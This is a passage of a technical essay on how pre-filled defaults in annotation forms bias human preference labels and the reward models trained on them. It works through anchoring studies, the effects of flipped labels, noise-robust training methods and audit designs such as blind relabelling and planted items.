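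These shifts changed the apparent findings. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With GPT-4's suggestions listed below the text, they found 19. A health department relying on the second set of labels might conclude that residents cared much more about statistics than the first set would suggest.

Showing annotators GPT-4's suggested labels also made GPT-4 look better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues graded the suggestions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same suggestions averaged 0.47 against the labels people had chosen without help and 0.79 against those they had chosen after seeing the suggestions.

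Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Annotators failed 11.6% of the questions that tested their basic understanding, with no significant difference between the forms. The suggestions didn't save time either. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted themes and 78 seconds with GPT-4's themes listed below the text. Some of the extra time probably went to answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions tended to feel more confident in their answers.

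Without an answer key, nobody can say how many of the additional labels were mistakes. Some may have been improvements, because a suggestion can remind annotators of a theme they overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 themes. An annotator choosing between two responses has only two options to consider, so this benefit would be smaller, and the shift towards the default might be too.

The participants were crowdworkers with no particular connection to the communities they were reading about. Specialists might rely less on suggestions, but would probably still be influenced by them. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), a study of people correcting software's grammatical analyses, cites experiments in which experts also showed anchoring, though less than people in the earliest studies.

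### Agreement produced by the form

A shared default can increase agreement between annotators without making anyone more accurate, which matters because developers often treat agreement as a sign of good labels. If two annotators independently fill in an empty form and are each equally likely to choose A or B, they will agree half the time. If the form opens with A selected and each now chooses A 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the items, even though the responses are no easier to tell apart.

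Beck and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies that use agreement to show that pre-annotations produce good data. They cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that errors were more systematic when people corrected pre-annotations and more random when they labelled from scratch. Combining several people's labels partly cancels out random errors, but not errors that everyone has copied from the same default.

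*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) is closer to preference labelling, because its participants rated replies from conversational systems. Only some of them saw an anchor. In the first of two setups, the anchor raised the consistency of ratings (where 1 is perfect) from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence.

In the second setup, the anchor made coherence ratings more consistent but readability ratings less consistent. The first setup had only 40 participants, and the anchor was not a default that they could leave in place. The experiment shows that a displayed value can change how consistently people rate chatbots, but greater consistency is not evidence that the ratings were better.

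### A rejected response presented as the annotator's choice

Wu's swapped-choice experiment used actual preference comparisons. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data, and four of these pairs involved a swap. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants objected to none of theirs.

A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was not the one they had chosen. The explanations suggest that more participants than this count includes had at least some memory of their choice. In 34.5% of the trials, the participant did not object to the swap but gave an explanation that fitted the response they had originally selected. The explanation fitted the substituted response in 21% and was too vague to match either in 35.5%. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking.

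If everyone whose explanation fitted their original choice would also have corrected a wrong default, the detection rate would rise from 9% to 43.5%. This estimate is generous, since some explanations may have fitted the original choice by chance, but it shows how uncertain the 9% figure is for a form that invites corrections.

Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Wu argues that silent doubts make no practical difference because they leave the label unchanged. This would be true of an annotator who doubted a default and submitted it anyway, but participants in the experiment had already made their choice, and nobody asked them to confirm or revise it.

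The experiment therefore shows that people can lose track of a preference they have just expressed. It doesn't measure how often they would leave a wrong default in place on a form where they could see both responses side by side and change the selection, which the explanation page didn't allow.

Many of the preferences may have been weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A swap between two responses of similar quality is easier to miss. Such mistakes may still matter, because Wu found in separate experiments with reward models that errors on close pairs did more damage than errors on clear ones.

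### The influence of an empty form

Even without a pre-filled answer, the design of a form can affect preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game. One group saw each route's total score, and another saw its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but each group's preferences matched the measure it saw more closely than the preferences of a group that saw neither.

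Each group had about 40 people, who had already learned the game's scoring rules. The displayed numbers were accurate and relevant, so it made sense to use them. An earlier annotator's score might influence preference labels in a similar way, but annotators would have less reason to trust it.

In a smaller experiment with nine people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question. When they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path people preferred, people made a small but significant shift towards judging paths by their scores. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly move preferences towards regret.

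Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, provide larger-scale evidence that layout matters. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a form for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. In two versions, annotators went through all their tweets once for hate speech and once for offensive language. Annotators marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they labelled offensive language first, but 54.4% when they labelled it second. The researchers suggest that fatigue may have made the second set of labels less reliable.

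An empty form is a useful comparison for a carry-forward default, but the wording, layout and order of tasks can still influence how annotators fill it in. An experiment on defaults would need to keep these the same in both groups, or it could mistake their effects for the effect of the default.

### Direct tests of carried preferences

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to either a form with their earlier preference between two language-model responses already filled in or an empty form. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, so the study has only the empty-form group. A second group with those choices already selected would have shown how much a default changes the answers.

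The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences, because people were so inconsistent when they repeated the weaker ones. An experiment on defaults would need to keep the weaker preferences. They are probably the ones a default changes most and the ones where it is hardest to tell whether a change is an error.

The closest test of a carried-forward score uses language models as judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines what happens when a judge sees the score from an earlier round while evaluating a revised text, and concludes that seeing the earlier score makes the new evaluation less independent.

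A carry-forward default seems most natural in this situation, where an old score is attached to a new version of the same response. The experiment can show that an earlier score influences a fresh judgment, but not how often a person would submit the old score without making a new judgment, because a language model doesn't get tired or leave a score alone to save a click.

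## What a reward model learns from carried labels

An uncorrected default can weaken, reverse or remove a preference in the training data, depending on what the form carries forward. To compare these outcomes, suppose annotators with a blank form prefer response B to response A 70% of the time. A reward model that fits this share exactly scores B about 0.85 higher than A, because a gap of ln(0.70/0.30) corresponds to a 70% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula.

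Now suppose the form opens with one response already selected. Annotators who agree with the selection keep it. Those who would have chosen the other response correct it with probability 0.357, the rate from the German benefits survey. If g is the share of forms that open with B selected, then

share of labels for B = 0.357 × 0.70 + 0.643 × g.

The labels are a weighted average of the annotators' preference and the default label, and at this detection rate the default has almost twice the weight. The detection rate is again only illustrative.

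### When the form carries a side

Suppose the form opens with the side that won the last comparison already selected, and the system shuffles the two responses each time. The default is then B on half the forms, whatever the responses contain. With g = 0.5, annotators record B as better 57% of the time. The reward model still scores B higher, but the learned difference shrinks from +0.85 to +0.29.

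B's lead over an even split falls from 20 percentage points to about 7, which is 35.7% of the original lead. The lead also shrinks in proportion to the detection rate for other preferences and detection rates, so the same response stays ahead as long as annotators correct some labels.

The reward model can't learn to favour the left side, because it scores each response separately and is never told where a response appeared on the screen. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the more general point that a reward model that scores responses against a written rubric has less capacity to learn a label bias when that bias depends on information the rubric leaves out.

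Shuffling is essential here. If the newer model's response always appears on the right, a carried "left" is a vote for the older model.

### When the form carries an old verdict

Suppose annotators preferred A last month, but the developer has since revised B, and 70% of them would now choose it. Every form still opens with A selected. With g = 0, annotators record B as better only 25% of the time, and the learned difference reverses to −1.10.

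Collecting more labels of this kind would only increase the reward model's confidence that A is better. Even if every annotator would choose B on a blank form, B would get only 35.7% of the labels. In the original example, B would get a majority only if annotators corrected at least 71% of the wrong defaults.

Forms with a stale default may produce only some of the labels for a given kind of pair. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate the overall effect. The paper is about the hypothesis that stress changes what annotators prefer, but its arithmetic applies to any error that pushes labels in one direction. If a condition shifts the probability of choosing B by δ and affects a fraction f of the labels, the overall probability shifts by f × δ.

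Here the stale default lowers the probability that a label favors B from 70% to 25%, so δ, the change in that probability, is −0.45. If stale defaults affect 10% of the labels, B's share falls to 65.5% and the learned reward difference falls to +0.64. The learned preference reverses once stale defaults affect more than 44% of the labels.

Stale labels can also distort a reward model's scores for other responses. The model isn't told that A is the older text, but it can learn whatever distinguishes A from B. If the revision to B added a warning about a drug interaction, stale labels favoring A are evidence that answers without the warning are better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar risk in the Skywork data, which developers had used to train four reward models. When a feature appears more often in preferred responses, a model can learn it as a shortcut and may rely on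 it too much. One stale label would hardly matter, but hundreds following the same revision could train the reward model to penalize it.

### When the form carries a score

Suppose A has received a 3 on a five-point scale and the form for B opens at 3. On a blank form, annotators would give B a 4 in 70% of cases and a 2 in the other 30%, so the default is always wrong. Annotators correct it to 4 in 25% of cases and to 2 in 11%. In the remaining 64%, they leave the 3 in place, and B ties with A.

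What the reward model learns depends on how the developer treats ties. If the developer drops them, B still wins 70% of the remaining comparisons and the learned difference stays at +0.85, but almost two-thirds of the data is lost. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each response, B's share is 57% and the difference falls to +0.29, the same as with a carried side.

Dropping ties does more harm than this example suggests, because annotators probably notice large quality differences more often than small ones. Suppose 100 pairs differ by one point and another 100 differ by three, and annotators correct 35.7% of the first group and 80% of the second. About 36 one-point pairs and 80 three-point pairs remain, so one-point pairs fall from half of the data to 31%.

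Developers sometimes remove close pairs on purpose. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) dropped the UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less to get cleaner data for an experiment, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. A form that carries scores forward could cause a similar share to be lost without anyone deciding to remove them.

Annotators may also correct a carried score only part of the way. If A has a 2 and B deserves a 5, an annotator who starts from the carried 2 might raise B's score only to 3. B still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from three points to one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model mainly needs to put responses in the right order, because developers use it to find the better ones. On this view, the smaller gap does much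 less harm than a reversed order would.

The size of the gap does matter to training methods that use it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review three of them. Suppose a developer converts a three-point gap to "significantly better" and a one-point gap to "slightly better". Anchoring would then change the training signal as follows:

| Method | Three-point gap | One-point gap |
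|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum difference between the rewards | 3 | 1 |
| Give stronger preferences more weight | 3 | 1 |
| Treat the label as a probability that B is better | 95% | 75% |

In the last row, the learned difference falls from 2.94 to 1.10. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning from the data, rather than setting by hand, how large a difference in reward each grade represents, including a range for responses that are about equal. But if a default creates many false ties, their method would probably learn too wide a range for "about equal", since it can't distinguish a tie the annotator chose from a score the annotator left untouched.

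### When errors run in series

The defaults so far came from outside the series or pointed to a random response. Errors accumulate differently when each label becomes the next default. Suppose annotators make several comparisons for the same prompt, each between a response from an older model and one from a newer model. The form always preselects the response from the model that won the previous comparison. On a blank form, annotators would prefer the newer model 70% of the time.

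If the first form opens with an old verdict favoring the older model, the newer model wins 25% of first comparisons, 41% of second, 51% of third and 58% of fourth. Its share approaches 70% if the series continues, but it averages 44% over the first four comparisons. Splitting the work by prompt creates many such short series, and when each one starts with the old verdict, the older model keeps its advantage across the dataset.

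A blank first form removes this bias. The newer model then wins 70% of comparisons at every position, but the labels within a series still resemble each other. In the 30% of series where the older model wins the first comparison, the newer model wins only 25% of second comparisons. The training data may therefore contain several wrong labels for one prompt and none for another.

A standard formula from survey sampling, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also use, gives the amount of information lost this way. If labels come in groups of n and the average correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent labels is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the series of four, ρ is about 0.50, so 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 400 independent ones.

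The loss of information can be far greater in larger groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators split into groups of 200, with everyone in a group working under the same conditions. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration and note that nobody has measured this correlation in RLHF. A default shown to everyone who labels the same pair could produce such a correlation.

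When responses are grouped by model, annotators may judge the older model's first and then receive the newer model's with the old verdicts filled in. Nearly all the stale labels then favour the older model. These errors shift the average as well as making it less precise, so adding annotators wouldn't remove the shift.

### Training on flipped labels

To test how reward models respond to wrong labels, Wu took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public preference dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, selected at random. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

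Wu then measured the reward margin, which is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. Wu estimated that flipping 16.3% of the training labels halves the margin for the smaller model, and that the larger model's margin halves at 32.6%.

In the earlier example, 32% of labels on the carried side are flipped, because half the defaults are wrong and annotators miss 64.3% of those. The larger model's margin halved at almost exactly that flip rate, and the smaller model's at half of it.

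Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model puts in the right order, fell much less. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice anything wrong. The smaller model also began to rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

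These random flips made the model less confident without making it confidently wrong more often. A carried side has a similar effect, shrinking the learned difference without changing its direction. The result provides little evidence about the effect of an old verdict that always favours the same response.

In a second experiment, closer to that situation, Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins (the clear pairs) in one version of the data, and the 30% with the smallest margins (the close pairs) in another. Flipping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, but flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model changed its preference on 23% of test pairs after the clear pairs were flipped and on 40% after the close pairs were flipped. Flipping half of all labels at random changed its preference on only 44%.

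This result is worrying for carry-forward defaults because annotators are probably least likely to correct them on close pairs. But it may overstate the danger. Wu reversed the label on every pair in the closest 30%, whereas some defaults would be right and annotators would correct some of the wrong ones. Wu also chose the flips at random or by margin, not from carried answers, so the results can't show how much damage a real default would do.

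Other studies differ on how harmful random flips are. Wu cites work by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models seemed robust when fewer than 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. Xu and colleagues cite Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that a 10% increase in flips could reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%. The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured, since the harm in Wu's own results looks mild when measured by accuracy but serious when measured by margin.

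### From reward scores to a model's behaviour

Developers can use a reward model without further training by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select from up to 64 of them. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded the selections.

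Selection with that same model improved the grade by 0.335. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% there was none, because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which response people preferred. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with half its labels flipped, gave higher scores to its selections as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think that selection was working.

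Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. Given one copy each of A and B, it always picks B if the reward model has learned to score B above A, whether by 0.29 or 0.85. If the model has learned to score B 1.10 below A, selection always picks A.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score gap. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, ideal training multiplies the odds of B relative to A by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the example.

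| What the form shows | Learned difference | Odds of B multiplied by (λ = 1) | Odds of B multiplied by (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | +0.85 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Carried side | +0.29 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Old verdict for A | −1.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A weaker penalty partly makes up for the preference that the carried side has diluted. With the old verdict, it makes the mistake worse.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how such an error spreads through a model's behaviour. The paper studies the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but much of the mathematics applies to any unwanted trait. Training makes a trait more common if it tends to occur in the responses with the highest rewards. The effect also depends on how often the original model shows the trait.

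Suppose stale labels give responses in an older model's style an extra reward of 0.5, and all responses are otherwise equal. With λ = 1, training would increase that style from 20% of responses to 29%. If the original model used it in 1% of responses, the share would rise to 1.6%.

Such a change might be hard to spot. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, and according to Lambert it largely shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Tests of mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, would probably not reveal that a reward model had learned outdated preferences about tone.

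### Why corrections for random errors can fail

Several training methods tolerate wrong labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label has the same known probability ε, below one half, of being flipped. The paper develops its method for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but explains that the method also works for reward models.

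Write L(recorded) for the usual penalty on the recorded label, and L(reversed) for the penalty if the label were the other way round. Their corrected penalty is

[(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over many random flips, this equals the penalty the correct labels would have produced. In effect, it replaces the recorded share of labels for B with (share − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For the carried side, the recorded share is 0.571 and ε is 0.3215, so the corrected share is 0.70 and the learned difference returns to +0.85.

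The correction does not replace the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.8 here, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. The developer would therefore need about eight times as many labels to get the same guarantee as with ε = 0.

When a form opens at "left", annotators never record "right" by mistake, but they record "left" in 64.3% of cases where they prefer the response on the right. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that, for a reward model, errors depending only on position are equivalent to random flips at the average rate, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. Here the average of 0% and 64.3% is again 32%.

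Their own remedy doesn't require the developer to know the flip rate. It uses penalties whose values for a label and its reverse add up to a constant, so random flips don't change which reward model fits best. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 66.2% under the usual penalty, but only from 92.2% to 82.2% under the best of theirs.

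Neither method can correct an old verdict. Both assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the responses, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. The correction for random flips moves the recorded share further from 50%, so it increases the lead of whichever response is ahead. In the example, only 25% of labels favour B. Assuming a flip rate of 10% would lower this to 19% and change the learned difference from −1.10 to −1.47. Assuming a rate of 32% would make the corrected share negative, and the training penalty would keep falling as the model scored A further above B.

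Xu and colleagues estimate the flip probability for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the rewards are. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training can reverse the label's influence.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback with simulated label flips that depended on features of the pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, it put 70.8% of test pairs in the right order, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, which was slightly worse than guessing. The test favoured Xu and colleagues' method because the part that detects flips had the same mathematical form as the process that created them, although they gave it less information.

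A carried-forward verdict would be harder to detect. The method assumes that annotators' errors on a given pair are equally likely in either direction, but a default of A produces errors only in A's favour. Even if every label in the example were flipped, B would still win 30% of the time, not 25%. The method might still recover the right direction if it learned that labels on revised pairs are usually wrong. But its inputs don't record which response the form selected or whether the developer had revised one, so it would need to infer both from the text.

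In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead compare each label with those of similar responses and let training ignore a fixed share of the data that fits badly. This could remove an occasional stale score. But if most labels on revised responses are stale, the few that annotators corrected would look like the outliers.

Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews several that do this or model systematic biases. These methods could help if some annotators check defaults and others submit them unchecked. They would help less if everyone sees the same misleading default, because the careful annotators would then disagree with the majority.

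If the developer knows that every form opened with A and that annotators correct 35.7% of wrong defaults, the developer can recover the original 70% by dividing the recorded 25% by 0.357. But preference datasets seldom include either fact.

### When a default improves the labels

Suppose the forms open with B instead, because an expert has read both responses carefully and chosen it. With g = 1, annotators record B as better 89% of the time, and the learned difference rises from +0.85 to +2.12. If the 30% who would have chosen A were mistaken, the reward model has learned more from the same number of labels. If they had different tastes, the default has hidden a real disagreement and made the model overconfident.

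When one response really is better, a default improves the labels if it is right more often than annotators with a blank form. As in the earlier break-even calculation, defaults are therefore more likely to help on hard pairs than on easy ones. A default that is right 70% of the time triples the learned difference, from +0.20 to +0.60, on pairs that annotators with a blank form judge correctly 55% of the time. It cuts the difference from +2.94 to +1.32 on pairs that they judge correctly 95% of the time. Unlike in the earlier calculation, annotators here can also change a correct default to the wrong label.

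Fresh labels may be noisy enough for good defaults to help. Pan and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP, another human-labelled dataset. Wu puts the noise in Anthropic's data at only 10% to 15%. The software may well have counted some differences of opinion as errors, so the 39% figure is weak evidence that annotators need a default.

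## How to audit for carried answers and design against them

Carried answers can distort checks of an annotator's consistency as well as agreement between annotators. An annotator who never changes a carried answer looks perfectly consistent, even if many of the answers are stale.

Filtering annotators by consistency can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues tried it on PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

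That does not establish that the remaining labels were better, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter would improve a reward model. They did not study defaults, but the filter's effect on carried verdicts is easy to work out.

Suppose 100 annotators judge many pairs twice, and the second form opens with their first verdict selected. Thirty of them never change the preselected verdict. The other 70 judge each pair afresh and repeat their own verdict about 68% of the time, as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. If the developer removes the 50 who repeat their verdicts least often, all 30 who never change the preselected verdict remain, and their share of the annotators rises from 30% to 60%.

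The filter works better when the form carries forward the selected side of the screen. An annotator who always leaves "left" selected will pick a different winner about half the time when the same pair returns in shuffled order, so they will look inconsistent. In either case, a repeated item measures the annotator's own consistency only if the second form opens with nothing selected.

Agreement between two rounds of labels is misleading for a similar reason. Biemer, in *Simple Response Variance*, sets out the standard formula. Let V be the variance of an answer when the same person answers the same item repeatedly, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in the two rounds. If V and the average answer are the same in both rounds, then

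expected disagreement = 2V(1 − ρ).

If annotators are wrong on 15% of items, V is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. With independent errors, the two rounds disagree on 25.5% of items. If a shared default raises the error correlation ρ to 0.5, they disagree on only 12.75%, although annotators are wrong just as often. A developer who assumed independent errors would then estimate the error rate at about 7%.

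Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, has the same weakness. In this example, kappa rises from 0.49 to about 0.75 if the right answers are split evenly between A and B. Four other tests can reveal more, although each misses something.

### Randomly show or hide the default

The most direct test is an experiment in which the system computes a default for every item but shows it on only a random half of the forms, keeping the wording, layout and order of items the same. The developer then compares how often the labels match the default in each half.

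Suppose the default is last month's verdict. If annotators match that verdict on 70% of forms where it is hidden and 79% of forms where it is displayed, displaying it moved a net 9% of labels towards the old verdict. The number of affected labels could be higher, because some annotators may react against the default and offset part of the effect.

Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. A developer would need about 3,500 labels in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 73%, and more if each annotator contributes many labels.

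The developer can randomize by form or by annotator. Randomizing by form gives more precise results, because the same people work under both conditions. But annotators who are used to defaults might read less carefully even when a form opens empty, which would make the two conditions look too similar. Including a small group that never sees defaults would help detect this.

Of the four tests, only this one directly measures how the display affects ordinary work, but it can't show whether the labels improved. Displaying either an expert's verdict or a stale one could change 9% of labels, so the developer would need other evidence to tell a correction from a mistake.

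### Plant items whose right answer has reversed

The second test measures how often annotators correct a default that is known to be wrong. The developer starts with pairs on which careful annotators agree that A is better, then edits one of the responses so that B is clearly better, for instance by adding a serious factual error to A. Annotators who have not seen the pair before receive one of three versions at random:

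- The edited pair, with A still selected.
- The edited pair on an empty form.
- The original pair with a trivial edit, and A still selected.

Suppose annotators choose B on 90% of the empty forms but on only 70% of the forms that open with A selected. They miss the new error 10% of the time without a default and 30% of the time with one, so the default accounts for 20 percentage points. The third version measures how often annotators change a default that is still right. Even a rate of a few per cent matters, because most defaults may be right.

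Survey researchers have sometimes had to judge this without planted errors. In the British experiment Jäckle describes, nearly 99% of people confirmed a reminder of what they had been doing at the previous interview, such as working or studying. Jäckle takes the few objections as evidence that respondents don't blindly confirm what they hear. But most reminders were presumably right, so we would also expect a rate near 99% if most people agreed without thinking.

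Planted errors are also an imperfect test, because the developer chooses how obvious they are. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught most altered digits but missed most breaches of the task's rules. The detection rate for planted factual errors is therefore weak evidence of how often annotators notice that a revised response has become slightly condescending.

If planted items are much more common than real reversals, annotators may become unusually alert. But if the developer plants only one in every 100 items, annotators must label 20,000 items to see 200 planted ones, and a detection rate of 70% would still be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The developer also has to keep the planted pairs out of the training data, or at least replace their labels with the known answers.

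### Relabel a sample blind

The third test checks existing labels. The developer draws a random sample, including labels that annotators changed and labels they left alone, and removes all trace of the earlier answers. Two new annotators then independently label each pair on an empty form.

Two labels per pair are necessary because people often disagree without any default. Suppose the two blind labels differ on 25.5% of pairs. If their errors are independent and equally common, each is wrong 15% of the time. If the original labels differ from the blind ones on 30% of pairs, the original error rate e satisfies

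e + 0.15 − 2 × 0.15e = 0.30, which gives e ≈ 0.21.

The original labels are therefore wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 15% for the blind ones. If the original labels had disagreed with the blind ones less often than the blind ones disagreed with each other, the same calculation would suggest that the default had made the original labels more accurate.

This test needs no change to the live form, but it can't show that a default caused the extra errors, because the original annotators might have been less skilled or more rushed. The calculation also fails if all the annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because their errors are then correlated.

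The US Census Bureau, which checks the quality of its surveys by interviewing some people again, learned how important it is to hide the first answers. *The 1991-92 Teacher Follow-up Survey Reinterview and Extensive Reconciliation*, by bureau researchers Jenkins and Wetzel, describes one such check, in which supervisors telephoned 1,314 current and former teachers, generally two to three weeks after the original survey. The supervisors were told to ask all the questions before comparing the answers, but the original answers were already written on their forms.

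The bureau had used 14 of the same questions in a 1989 check whose interviewers worked independently of the first answers. The later check, with the answers visible, found significantly fewer differences on 12 of the 14. The year and the staff also differed, so the comparison was not an experiment. Jenkins and Wetzel had hoped that supervisors would be better than ordinary interviewers at ignoring the original answers, but concluded that the visible answers had reduced the number of differences found. They recommended an independent interview first, then a separate step to resolve differences.

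The supervisors also asked teachers why their answers had changed, which worked less well than the researchers had hoped. More than half the reasons fell outside the options on the form, and about 43% of those were "don't know" or a general statement that the teacher had misunderstood the question. Annotators may find it just as hard to explain why they preferred a different response last week.

A related problem affected the bureau's Current Population Survey. For one group of households, interviewers asked the questions again and then resolved any differences to get a more accurate answer. For another group, they repeated the interview independently. Biemer and Forsman (1992), in *On the quality of reinterview data*, found that the two groups' results were inconsistent and traced the problem to errors in the group where differences were resolved. This fits the teacher survey results, although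 other mistakes in resolving the differences could have contributed.

In *Estimating the Error in Labor Force Data Using Markov Latent Class Analysis*, Biemer and Bushery warn against treating the resolved answers as the truth, as some researchers had done, because those answers also contained substantial errors. Preference labelling has a similar problem when a senior annotator settles disagreements while looking at both earlier labels, so the final verdicts are a poor standard for judging a default.

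Biemer and Bushery estimated error rates without reinterviewing anyone about the same month, using people's answers from three successive months and a statistical model of how employment changes. By their estimates, the survey correctly classified between 72% and 86% of unemployed people, depending on the year and on whether people answered for themselves. The model assumes that errors in different months are independent. Carried answers would break that assumption if a developer applied the method to three rounds of labels, since an error in one round becomes the default in the next.

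### Count repeats between successive items

The fourth test needs only an ordered log of which side annotators chose on each item. It applies when the form preselects the last chosen side and the system shuffles the two responses for each item. As in the earlier example of response inertia, the baseline repeat rate is 50% if annotators favour neither side.

Suppose that on a share c of items they let the default decide. Those answers always repeat the previous side, while the remaining answers repeat it half the time by chance. Then

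repeat rate = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

If the chosen side repeats in 5,600 of 10,000 successive pairs of items, the repeat rate is 56% and c, the share of answers carried forward, is 12%. Half of those carried answers match what the annotator would have chosen, and the other half, about 6% of all labels, are wrong. Chance variation makes the repeat rate uncertain by about one percentage point, which puts c between 10% and 14%.

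In this example, annotators leave the default untouched on 56% of the forms, but on most of those they read the responses and happen to prefer the same side again. Counting every untouched default as a carried answer would overstate the problem almost fivefold.

A preference for one side can produce the same result. If annotators judge each item independently but choose the left response with probability L, they repeat the previous side at a rate of L² + (1 − L)². When L is 67%, that rate is about 56%.

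Counting all the left and right answers would expose carried answers if every annotator leaned the same way. If half lean left and half lean right, each side wins 50% of the time and the count looks balanced. Counting each annotator's answers separately would help, unless an annotator's habit changes between sessions.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a mouse-tracking study that randomised response order, found no overall preference for the first or second response. This is some reassurance that L is often close to 50%, but opposite habits could still cancel out in the overall figure.

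The better solution is to combine this test with the first one. Let R be the repeat rate when the form displays the last side, and b the rate when it opens empty. Assuming the same habits in both groups,

c = (R − b)/(1 − b).

The share of labels that the display made wrong is R − b. If R is 56% and b is 53%, annotators carried about 6% of answers and the display made 3% of labels wrong. If b is also 56%, the default had no detectable effect. With 10,000 pairs of items in each group, chance alone makes the difference uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points, and variation between annotators usually adds to that uncertainty.

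Auditors can adapt the test to scores if the items come in random order. Suppose annotators who start with an empty form give the scores 1 to 5 with frequencies of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. By chance, they would repeat the previous score on about 26% of items, the sum of the squared frequencies. If responses to the same prompt appear consecutively, they may deserve similar scores, so 26% may be too low a baseline.

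Counting repeats doesn't work when the carried answer is an old verdict on a lightly edited pair, because annotators should usually give the same verdict again. Where the method does work, it estimates how many labels are wrong but can't identify which ones.

### Records worth keeping

These tests are much easier if the annotation system keeps paradata, the records of how an annotator gave each answer. For a form with a default, the useful ones are:

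- the answer the form opened with, who or what supplied it, and when
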